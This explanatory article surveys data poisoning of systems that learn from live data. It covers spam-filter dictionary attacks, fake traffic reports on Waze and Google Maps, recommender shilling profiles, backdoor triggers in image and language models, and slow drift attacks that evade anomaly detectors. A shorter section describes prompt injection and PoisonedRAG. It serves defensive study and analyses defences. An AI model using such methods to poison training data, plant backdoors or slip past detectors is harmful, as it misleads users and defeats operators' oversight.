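# Data poisoning of systems that learn from live data: attacks, attacker effort and defences based on source diversity

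## Systems that learn from live data

Data poisoning means putting false or misleading observations into the data that a machine learning system learns from, in order to change what it learns. An observation is one item of that data, such as an email, a star rating, a web page or a speed report from a phone. The attack is easiest to picture on systems that keep learning after their release from data that strangers send. An attacker can poison such a system without breaking into it, because its users send it data as part of normal use. The questions for its operator are how much a single contributor can change what it learns, how much effort that would take, and which designs limit the change.

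In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack, on a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, to 2006. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but in the real incidents they list, attackers gained that control after release because the systems kept updating on new data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself in real time from Twitter conversations, lasted less than 24 hours in 2016 before the company took it down. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's filter. Someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify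 that family.

### The learning loop

The system accepts or discards each observation that arrives. It may discard one because it looks too unusual, for example. Accepted observations change a model or a profile (a learned summary of what is normal or preferred for one person, device, network or item). The system then acts on what it has learned, for example by filing an email, colouring a road red on a traffic map or moving a product up a list. People respond to these actions, and their responses affect later observations.

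The update step can be as simple as an average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied intrusion detectors whose profile of normal network traffic is the mean of past examples; traffic too far from the mean raises an alarm. If the detector remembers everything, the *n*-th example **x** moves the mean **c** to

$$\mathbf{c}' = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{x}$$

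and each example counts for less than the one before it. If the detector keeps only a fixed number *n* of examples, every newcomer pushes out an old one, **x**ᵢ:

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_i)$$

If a system keeps a fixed number of examples, *n*, and drops an old one for each new one, the weight of a new example stays at 1/*n*. Designers accept this because network traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, and a profile that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly. Dropping old data also helps an attacker, who has to outweigh only the recent data.

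Systems differ a good deal in who can send them observations. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues examined SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the words in past messages, in an organisation that retrains it about once a week on everyone's incoming mail. Anyone who knows an address there can add to the training data. The researchers assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the filter would always learn the attacker's mail as spam. Even so, an attacker can fill the spam with words that are common in honest mail, and the filter will start to count those words as signs of spam. Some filters also learn from a button with which users correct mistakes, and an attacker needs mailboxes as well as messages to exploit it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a post on anti-abuse work at Google,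 Bursztein (2018) described advanced spammer groups who reported large amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Google says that Google Maps uses aggregate location data from people navigating with it to show traffic conditions. According to its developer documentation, the service combines live data with historical patterns, and relies more on the historical patterns for roads with few live signals. Waze, a navigation app Google bought in 2013, also uses the locations of its users' phones, and reroutes drivers when a detour is likely to be quicker. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, found that Waze had no reliable way to check whether a reported position was true, or whether it came from a phone at all. In their tests in Texas, five other US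 states and British Columbia, one slow virtual car always produced a traffic jam on the map when no other Waze users were on the road.

Waze can prolong a false jam by sending drivers around it, because their reports would have cleared it. The false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no other car came past, but Waze cleared a jam within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal.

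Recommenders learn what to show each user from ratings, clicks or purchases, and they usually take data from anyone with an account. App store rankings are similar. Bursztein gives an example from 2017, when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's stores. Here too, the system's output can make false data harder to correct, because fewer people see an item that has dropped down the list, so fewer leave honest ratings that could raise it again.

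Of the four systems, a language model trained on the web is open to the most contributors. Its developer collects text from public pages, so anyone who can publish or edit one of those pages can contribute, without an account with the developer. The feedback loop is also far slower than a map's. A false page has no effect on the model until the developer trains on a collection that includes it, and text that the model writes can end up on pages included in a later collection.

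### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Some tricks against learning systems leave the learning alone. A spammer once noticed, as Bursztein recounts, that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, in the hope that the filter would take them as a good sign. This is evasion: the attacker shapes one input so that a finished model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues draw the line by the stage at which the attack happens, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. The damage differs accordingly. An evasive email gets itself through, while a poisoned filter goes on misjudging mail from people who have nothing to do with the attacker, until someone repairs the training data or the model. (One kind of poisoning, the backdoor, needs both stages,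 because the attacker plants a trigger in training and shows it to the model later.)

Prompt injection is an attack on language models and the applications built around them. Vassilev and colleagues define it as exploiting the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attacker either types instructions into the system (direct injection) or plants them in a web page, document or email that the system fetches (indirect injection). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), attributes the weakness to instructions and data sharing one context window (the text a model has available while it answers) with no enforced separation between them. The model need not learn anything for the attack to work, and the planted text stops affecting it once that text has left the window, but actions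 the model has already taken, such as sending an email, are not undone.

The line between data poisoning and indirect prompt injection blurs when a system stores what it reads. Zhang and colleagues list one attack, PoisonedRAG, under both. It plants documents in the collection that a language model searches before answering. The model's parameters never change, but the collection does, so the next person who asks the same question may get the planted document too. Persistence seems a more useful test than the label. If false material stays in something that the system consults later, for other people or other tasks, it works like data poisoning and calls for similar defences.

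### Append-only access

The outsiders in all these cases can add observations but cannot alter or delete what others have sent. Kloft and Laskov describe this, in file-system terms, as having "append" permission on the training data but not "write" permission. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly, to include modifying existing training data, which an employee or an intruder in the database could do. Outsiders who send in reports or publish their own pages cannot remove honest observations, so they have to add enough data to outweigh them.

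A system with limited memory discards old observations to make room for new ones, so an attacker who adds enough data can displace honest data without altering it directly. The added data must still pass any checks the system applies before accepting it. In the detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, the attacker sends points that look innocuous enough to be accepted but still shift the mean in the desired direction. Often the attacker cannot choose the label either, as with the SpamBayes mail that always counts as spam.

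### A hundred phones on one road

Suppose a map service estimates the speed on a stretch of road from the reports of a hundred phones. Traffic is flowing freely, but one person wants the map to show a jam. This attacker owns some of the phones, perhaps one or perhaps many, and decides what speed they report and how often, but can't change what the other phones report. The service receives data on accounts, devices and positions, but not on which of them have the same owner. How much the attacker can change the displayed speed depends on how the service combines the reports.

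The artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of second-hand smartphones through Berlin. A green street turned red on Google Maps, which directed cars to other routes, according to the citation for the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams on Google* (2020) reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating with Google Maps, and that the jam registered only while the cart kept moving. A later Android Authority article lists 99 phones, 99 Google accounts and 99 SIM cards.

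Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* relays another outlet's report that the jam also vanished when another vehicle using Maps drove past. A simple count would have kept the jam on the map, because the wagon's 99 phones outnumbered the one in the vehicle. The service was therefore presumably doing something other than counting phones, but a second-hand account of an art project is weak evidence of what that was.

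### Describing the attacker

A claim such as "one percent is enough" means little unless the reader knows what the attacker wants and what the one percent is a percentage of. Kloft and Laskov therefore specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and constraints before analysing what the best attack could achieve.

The attacker on the hundred-phone road wants only one false jam in one place. Another attacker might want to make the whole map so unreliable that drivers stop using it, which would take different reports and many more of them. Attackers' goals differ in the same way for email. Nelson and colleagues contrast a spammer, who is satisfied if the victim switches the filter off, with a company that wants only its competitors' bids to disappear from the victim's inbox.

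An attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the training data and the model to only what any user can see. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state exactly. This assumption is cautious but plausible, since someone who can listen to the same network traffic can build roughly the same profile. Attackers can also learn a lot through ordinary use. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars down empty roads, read the resulting speeds from the public map, and worked out a formula that predicted how Waze combined the reports. Waze favoured the larger group.

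Attacker effort is the number of observations and identities an attack needs, and the time and money it takes. These do not rise together, since one phone can send many reports and one person can hold many identities. A source is the account, device, site or organisation that an observation comes from, as far as the system can tell. A single attacker may run several false identities, called Sybil identities, that look like separate sources. Each of Weckert's had its own phone and SIM card. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes an attack on Waze that used a large number of "bot drivers" that had built up a reputation in the app. Free emulation software simulated them on one 16-core machine.

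### Two kinds of share

The poisoned share, the fraction that the attacker controls, can therefore refer to observations or to sources, and the two figures can differ widely. If the attacker on the hundred-phone road has one phone, and it sends as many reports as the other ninety-nine together, the attacker controls half of the observations but one percent of the sources. This can badly distort a service that averages all reports, but it hardly affects one that first reduces each phone's reports to a single figure. If the attacker instead has thirty of the phones, and they report as often as the others, both shares are thirty percent, even though one person controls all thirty phones.

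The unit used to measure an attacker's share of the data can mislead even without false identities. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 204 attack emails made up 2 percent of the training messages. Each contained a very long list of words, so together they held about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail, or about 86 percent of the total. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the number of messages is the more visible figure. That is relevant to what an administrator would notice, but the message count is less helpful for judging how much influence the attacker had.

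To defend against poisoning, Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or network addresses account for a large fraction of the training data. He also reports that when the industry began to limit how often each account or address could probe its systems, attackers acquired more accounts and addresses. Black-market forums now sell both.

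## Types of poisoning attack and how each works

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in what the attacker wants. Some attackers want to make a system less accurate for everyone. Others want it to make one particular mistake, or to learn a hidden behaviour that they can switch on later. The goal affects how much poisoned data they need and how easily an operator could notice the attack.

### Making the whole system less accurate

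An attacker who can only add data has no direct control over the model. The learner fits its model to the honest and poisoned observations together, and the attacker has to predict what will come out. Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation:

$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\hat\theta(D\cup P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D\cup P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta;\,D\cup P)$$

Here *D* is the honest data, *P* the poisoned observations and *θ* the model's parameters. *L* is the error the learner minimises in training, and *A* is the attacker's score for the fitted model. The attacker chooses the poisoned observations, the learner trains on them, and the attacker scores the fitted model and adjusts the observations.

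On the hundred-phone road, the fitting step may be a plain average, so the attacker can easily work out that the best false report is the lowest speed the service accepts. If the 99 honest phones report 50 km/h and the attacker's phone reports zero, the displayed speed falls to 49.5 km/h. Most models are harder to predict because one new point can change how they treat all the others.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved the problem for a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and tries to keep a margin on either side of it. Training points far from the boundary on the correct side have no effect on where it lies. The attacker looks for one point *x*<sub>c</sub>, with a fixed label, that maximises the classifier's error on a separate sample of *m* examples:

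$$\max_{x_c}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here *f* is the classifier trained with the attack point included, and *y*<sub>k</sub> is the correct label of example *x*<sub>k</sub>, either +1 or −1. A term is zero if the example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and grows as the example moves further toward the wrong side.

The search starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped. Moving this point slightly shifts the boundary smoothly, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate which direction would raise the error fastest. They moved the point a little in that direction, updated the classifier and repeated this until the error stopped rising.

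Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they describe, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, a much larger increase than flipping a random label caused. Results varied a lot between runs because the samples were small. The attacker knew all the training data, which the researchers call generally unrealistic, although a real attacker could use similar data instead.

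### An upper limit on the damage

A search like this can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It therefore gives only a minimum for the damage an attacker can do, and an operator would also like to know the maximum. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) calculates an upper limit for a simpler model, a straight line used in databases.

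A database index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number. A learned index uses a model to predict the key's position in the sorted list, then searches nearby until it finds the key. The curve that relates keys to positions is, apart from its scale, the cumulative distribution function of the keys. Many learned indexes fit straight lines to short stretches of this curve. For *m* keys in increasing order, the learner chooses the slope *w* and intercept *b* that give the smallest mean squared error:

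$$E=\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w x_i+b-i)^2$$

The attacker adds a limited number of keys to make *E* as large as possible, which is again a two-level problem. Each added key moves every larger key up one position, so it changes many of the points that the line has to fit.

Sato and colleagues proved that if adding a single key does any damage, the most damaging key lies directly next to a legitimate one. To add several keys, an earlier attack by Kornaropoulos and colleagues added the most damaging key, then the next most damaging, and so on, but this is not always the best strategy. If the legitimate keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the step-by-step attack adds 12 and then 10, but adding 37 and 38 does more damage.

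Sato and colleagues found an upper limit on the error an attack can cause by giving the attacker two unrealistic advantages. The attacker could add duplicate keys, and the learner had to commit to a slope before the attacker chose the keys. Both changes can only help the attacker, so no real attack can exceed this limit. In their main tests, with 1,000 legitimate keys, the limit averaged about 3 percent above the error from the step-by-step attack and was never more than 25 percent above it. The gap was sometimes wider in tests with other numbers of keys.

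An operator can use the limit to calculate how many keys outsiders may add before the error could exceed some tolerance. That number may be small, because adding 4 percent more keys in the experiments raised the squared error by up to ten times. The practical damage was milder, as adding 20 percent more keys made lookups take up to 1.6 times as long. Adding the same number of random keys made almost no difference.

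Methods that discount outliers offer little protection here because the poisoned keys sit among the legitimate ones. The guarantee also applies only to a single straight line, while a full learned index combines many models in layers.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

For the spam filter SpamBayes, the attacker can work out the best strategy without any search. Nelson and colleagues based their 2008 attack on how the filter scores each word *w*:

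$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

*N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and honest emails in the training data, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of those emails that contain the word *w*. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it marks messages scoring above 0.9 as spam and those between 0.15 and 0.9 as "unsure".

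Each word's score is independent of the other words in the email, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail is therefore to include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings.

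Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 honest emails. One word has appeared in 100 honest emails and 10 spam emails, and a rarer word in 10 honest emails and one spam email. Both score 0.09, a sign of honest mail. After 101 attack emails that contain both words, the first scores 0.52, which SpamBayes ignores as uninformative, and the rarer word scores 0.91, which counts as strong evidence of spam. The scores of words that appear in most emails hardly change.

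In the experiment, the filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails with the Usenet list made it misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The attack emails made up 1 percent of the messages but a far larger share of the words. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. The attack barely changed how the filter classified spam, but a victim who turned the filter off would see all the spam.

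### Causing one particular mistake

The second attack by Nelson and colleagues aims to block one expected email, or one type of email. For example, a company that wants to hide a competitor's bid can send the victim spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees. Since the attacker needs only the words likely to appear in the bid, the attack emails can be much shorter than a dictionary.

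The researchers tried this on 20 target emails, starting each time with a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30 percent of a target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32 percent of them. A partial guess can succeed because the attack raises the scores of the words it includes by more than it lowers the scores of the others.

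Checking labels would not expose this attack, because the attack emails really are spam and are labelled correctly. In a small trial, Nelson and colleagues measured each email's effect by training the filter with and without it and comparing the filter's accuracy on other mail. This test caught every dictionary attack email but could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because those emails affected how the filter would classify a message that had not yet arrived.

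The map service has the same problem with reports that are true but misleading. Weckert's phones really were moving slowly through Berlin, but the service wrongly treated them as evidence of slow cars.

Image models are vulnerable to a less visible version of this attack. They represent each picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker can alter a picture so that its embedding resembles that of a different subject, while a person sees hardly any change. The caption still matches what the person sees, but the model learns to connect the caption with the other subject. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Shadowcast, an attack of this general kind on models that handle both images and text. It makes the embeddings of two concepts similar, so that the model describes the second when someone shows it the first.

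### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model give a particular response to a trigger, which the attacker can supply later. According to Li and colleagues, the trigger can be a pattern in an image, a particular word or sentence, or a style of writing. The model keeps its usual accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor unless the test data happens to contain the trigger.

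To see why both can happen at once, suppose that a fraction *ε* of the training observations is poisoned. The training error is then a weighted average:

$$L(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{honest}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

In an attack on general accuracy, the model can usually reduce its error on the poisoned examples only by increasing its error on the honest ones. A rare trigger avoids most of this trade-off. Honest examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise the attacker's response to it. A model with enough capacity can therefore reduce both errors together.

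The rest of the poisoned input also leads the model to rely on the trigger, because it doesn't match the label. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to pictures of cats and labels them "dog". Everything else in the pictures looks like a cat, and the model has learned from thousands of correctly labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs. Only the square explains the wrong label, so training gives it a lot of weight.

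SpamBayes offers a simple calculation of why rarity matters. Its adjusted score for a word is

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

where *N*(*w*) is the number of training emails that contain the word, *x* is the default score and *s* is the weight of that default. Take *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, and suppose that an invented word appears in ten spam emails and nowhere else. Its score is 0.95, whether the filter has trained on a thousand emails or a million. To change the score of a common word, an attacker would have to outweigh all its honest uses, which grow with the size of the data.

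This is only an analogy for neural networks, which adjust many parameters together. Experiments are needed to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to attack a language model. In SpamBayes, a single word would not usually decide how an email is classified, since the filter combines many words. A spammer would also prefer a trigger that makes spam look honest, which requires attack emails labelled "honest". Nelson and colleagues left such emails out of their experiments but noted that they could enable more powerful attacks.

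Early backdoor research mostly concerned models that handled only images or only text. More recent attacks use the two together. In one, which Li and colleagues attribute to Walmer and colleagues (2022), the backdoor activates only when the image and the text each contain part of the trigger. Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a mismatch between a picture and its description, such as the wrong colour, as the trigger. A defender searching for strange patterns or words would probably miss this trigger, because the picture and the description can each look normal.

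Most of the poisoning attacks on these combined models that Li and colleagues review are backdoors or other targeted attacks. Few aim only to lower overall accuracy, which was the goal of the 2012 work on support vector machines.

### Fake rating profiles

In a recommender, the attacker usually wants to promote or demote an item. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) calls these "push" and "nuke" attacks. The attacker opens fake accounts and uses each one to give the target item the highest or lowest score. Each account also rates other items, so that it looks like a real user whose tastes are similar to other users'.

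Similarity matters because many recommenders use a nearest-neighbour method. To predict how user *u* would rate item *i*, the system finds the users *v* whose past ratings are most similar and combines their opinions:

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v}\text{sim}(u,v)\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|\text{sim}(u,v)|}$$

Here *r*<sub>v,i</sub> is neighbour *v*'s rating of the item, and a bar marks a user's average rating. A fake profile affects the prediction only if it is similar enough to become a neighbour.

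*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues) gives an example with a reader, Alice, and seven other genuine users. The user most like her disliked a certain book, so the system predicts that she would give it 2 out of 5. The book's author then adds three fake profiles. One of them matches Alice better than any real user does, so the prediction rises to 5.

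Mobasher and colleagues compare several ways to fill in the other ratings:

- A random profile uses ratings scattered around the average for the whole system. The attacker needs to know very little, but the attack is not very effective.
- An average profile gives each item roughly its own average rating. This works much better against systems that compare users, but the attacker has to know or estimate those averages, at least for a small subset of items.
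- A bandwagon profile gives top ratings to well-known bestsellers, which many real users have also rated. Finding out which items are popular is usually easy.

Systems can also compare items instead of users, predicting Alice's opinion of a book from her own ratings of similar books. Average and bandwagon profiles generally work poorly against these systems. Mobasher and colleagues therefore proposed a "segmented" attack, which targets a group with known tastes, and reported that it was effective. For example, the author of a children's fantasy book could give top ratings to that book and the Harry Potter series, and the lowest ratings to everything else. The system would then tend to recommend the book to Harry Potter readers.

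The 2024 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* traces random and average profiles to the field's early years, when researchers designed attacks by hand. The two-level formulation also applies to recommenders, where the attacker chooses the fake ratings and the score is the target item's position.

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, constructed a case in which the system never learns which neighbours to trust, even though honest users keep rating items. All honest users agree about every product, but each has rated only some of them. The attacker copies every honest profile and fills the gaps with wrong ratings, so half of all accounts are fake.

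When the system predicts a user's next rating, it finds three groups of profiles that are equally similar to the user's. Honest users who have rated the product and the copies of their profiles give the right answer. Copies of honest users who have not rated it give the wrong answer. The originals of those copies have no rating for the product, so a third of the neighbours are wrong. This happens for every second product, however many ratings the user has already given, because each new rating eliminates honest and fake neighbours in equal numbers.

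Yan and Van Roy compared this with methods that estimate the probability of different patterns of taste. In the class they call linear, the estimate is a weighted mixture of what the system would learn from honest data alone and from fake data alone. Each rating by a real user shifts weight towards whichever part predicted it better. They proved that the average distortion *d* cannot exceed

$$d\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

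where *r* is the poisoned share of accounts and *n* is the number of products the user has rated. The distortion is the root-mean-square change in the predictions, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. If 10 percent of accounts are fake, about 21 ratings are enough to bring the limit down to 0.05. If half are fake, the formula requires about 139.

They also tested three methods on Netflix ratings, using 4,000 real users as honest training data. They added enough fake profiles to make up 10, 30 or 50 percent of the accounts, each promoting the same half of the 500 films. For a user with 40 ratings, the formula limits distortion at those three levels to about 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37 stars on Netflix's five-star scale. The two probability-based methods stayed below the limit throughout, while the nearest-neighbour method exceeded it by a wide margin. None was as accurate as Netflix's own system at the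 time.

The guarantee is less reassuring for someone worried about a push attack, because it applies to the average over all the products a user rates. A single product could still move much further. New users also get little protection, since the limit is loose when *n* is small. (Other designs limit how much each rater can influence a prediction.)

False predictions may also lead honest users to add misleading ratings. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people who saw manipulated predictions moved their ratings towards those predictions.

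The table below compares the four types of attack.

| Attack | Goal | Data needed | Visibility | Typical victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Make the system unreliable for everyone | 1 percent of messages in the SpamBayes test; about one image in 100 for a small classifier | Users notice the errors, but individual poisoned observations may look normal | Spam filters and learned database indexes |
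| Targeted error | Get one input or group wrong | 100 to 300 emails against an inbox of 5,000, plus some knowledge of the target | Low; the labels can all be correct | Someone expecting a particular email |
| Backdoor | Produce a chosen response to a trigger | Repeated examples that pair a rare trigger with that response | Very low until the trigger appears | Image, language and combined models |
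| Fake rating profiles | Promote or bury an item | Accounts whose ratings resemble those of real users | Low if the ratings look ordinary | Nearest-neighbour recommenders |

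## Slow attacks on profiles that keep updating

Many systems stop crude attacks by ignoring new observations that differ too much from what they have learned. On the hundred-phone road, suppose the map service keeps a profile of the usual speed, now 50 km/h, and ignores any report more than 20 km/h away from it. A phone that reports zero has no effect, but one that reports 30 km/h passes the check and lowers the usual speed slightly, so the service will soon accept 29. The attacker can keep lowering the speed this way without sending any report that the service would ignore.

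### How fast an attacker can drag an average

Kloft and Laskov calculated how quickly such an attack can progress. Their detector accepts an observation if it lies within a fixed radius *r* of the centre of its profile, and learns only from the observations it accepts. To make the detector accept a target point outside that radius, the attacker has to move the centre closer to the target. If the target starts three radii from the centre, the centre has to move two radii towards it.

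The best false observation lies on the straight line from the centre to the target, exactly one radius out. The detector would reject anything further away, and a point anywhere else would pull less strongly in the right direction. If the detector starts with *n* honest points and remembers everything, the first attack point is one of *n* + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points, the shift in radii is

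$$D_i=\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\;\le\;\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The attacker therefore needs at least *n*(*e*<sup>D</sup> − 1) points to move the centre by *D* radii. With *n* = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes about 6,390 points and a shift of three takes about 19,100.

Now suppose the detector has a fixed window of *n* points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average. Every attack point then moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it:

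$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

Two radii now take 2,000 points and three take 3,000. The attacker's effort grows in proportion to the distance, where before it grew exponentially.

Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average. Judging by the update rule, discarding the oldest point is probably worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as equivalent. The first points removed are honest ones near the original centre, so the attacker gains from each removal as well as each addition. If the attacker supplies all the new data, about 1,160 points are enough to move the centre two radii.

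A detector can also discard the stored point most similar to the new one, which ought to preserve some variety. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the attack still progressed linearly. When the data had many dimensions, the attack was even faster than against the detector that removes part of the average.

### The attacker's share sets a ceiling

Those figures assume that every new observation comes from the attacker. Normally honest observations keep arriving as well, and they pull the centre back. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of new observations. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/*n*. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it moves the current centre back by *D*/*n*. The expected shift changes as follows:

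$$E(D_{i+1})=E(D_i)+\frac{1}{n}\Big[\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big]$$

The backward pull grows as the centre moves away, until the two forces cancel at

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The expected shift never exceeds this ceiling, however long the attack lasts. For an expected shift of two radii, the attacker would have to supply more than two thirds of the data. With 5 percent of the data, the ceiling is about 0.053 radii, or roughly 1 km/h on the road. An attacker with thirty of the hundred phones, all reporting equally often, could lower the usual speed by about 8.6 km/h. Individual runs vary around these averages, but they vary less when the window is larger.

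The window size doesn't affect the ceiling, only how quickly the centre approaches it. With *n* = 1,000 and a 5 percent share, the centre gets halfway there after about 730 observations. With a window ten times as large, it would take ten times as many observations.

Once the centre has moved, a real detector would reject some honest observations, but the calculation assumes that it accepts them all. If the usual speed on the road falls to 45 km/h, the service stops accepting honest reports above 65 km/h, which would have pulled the centre back most strongly. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the attack can speed up.

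Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit, *α*, on the proportion of honest observations that the detector may reject. If it rejects more, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating. The ceiling then becomes

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With *ν* at 5 percent and *α* at 0.5 percent, it rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The operator needs a reliable estimate of how many honest observations the detector is rejecting. To get one, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from them.

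### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web server requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack generated with a standard penetration-testing tool. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

The attacks lay close to normal traffic. The centre had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii before the detector would accept them, and according to the formula, the attacker needed to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic to move it that far. The highest figure was for an attack on Microsoft's web server software. In a simulation, the attacker failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

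This is good evidence for the formula, but it may be less reassuring to an operator, because an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic would have narrowly missed the easiest target. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating that much traffic on a busy site would be very expensive. But the same number of false requests makes up a larger share on a quiet site or at night.

### Forgetting helps honest users and attackers alike

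A service that never forgets old data may be harder to poison, but it also adapts slowly to real changes, because the same formulas apply to honest data. Suppose long-term roadworks gradually slow traffic from 50 to 10 km/h, a change of two radii. A service that started with 1,000 reports needs at least 6,390 new ones before its profile catches up, and one that started with a million needs 6.39 million. Meanwhile, it may reject honest reports because they differ too much from an outdated average.

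A shorter memory would make the profile adapt faster to the roadworks, but also to an attacker's data. Capping the share of data that any one party can supply reduces how far an attacker can shift the profile, without slowing its response to changes that many people report.

### Teaching a network detector to expect surges

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed, and noted that a detector that updated its radius would also be open to attacks on the radius. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector that learns how much variation to expect. It monitors traffic across a large network using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

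An attacker who plans to send a surge of traffic along a route can prepare by sending varying amounts of junk along it. The PCA detector then learns that large swings on this route are normal. In early experiments, the detector missed 4 percent of surges after training on clean data. The miss rate doubled when the junk increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 4 percent, and reached 24 percent when the average increase was 10 percent.

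In a slower version, the attacker increased the junk over several weeks. When it grew by only 5 percent a week, the attacker had a 50 percent chance of evading the detector after three weeks. Each retraining made the next increase look less unusual. Keeping more PCA directions did not protect the detector.

Rubinstein and colleagues replaced ordinary PCA with a robust form that measures spread with medians, and poisoning had much less effect on the resulting detector. Medians are less sensitive to extreme values than variance is. The values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a variance of 2. If the last value changes to 100, the variance jumps to about 1,254, but the median distance from the median remains 1. An attacker who controls enough of the data can still move the median, and the breakdown point describes how much data that takes.

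### Becoming someone else's face

Face recognition systems store images or measurements of the owner's face as a template. Some add a new sample after each successful login, because people age, grow beards and use their phones in different light. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) investigated whether an attacker could use these updates to make the system accept both the attacker and the owner.

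The attacker had one photograph of the victim and wore coloured glasses whose pattern made the recognition model represent the face as somewhere between the two people's. Once the system accepted such an image, it added the image to the victim's template and became slightly more likely to accept the attacker's own face. The attacker then moved on to a pattern closer to their natural appearance, and eventually needed no glasses. The attacker also had to avoid too many rejections, since a phone may ask for a passcode after several failures.

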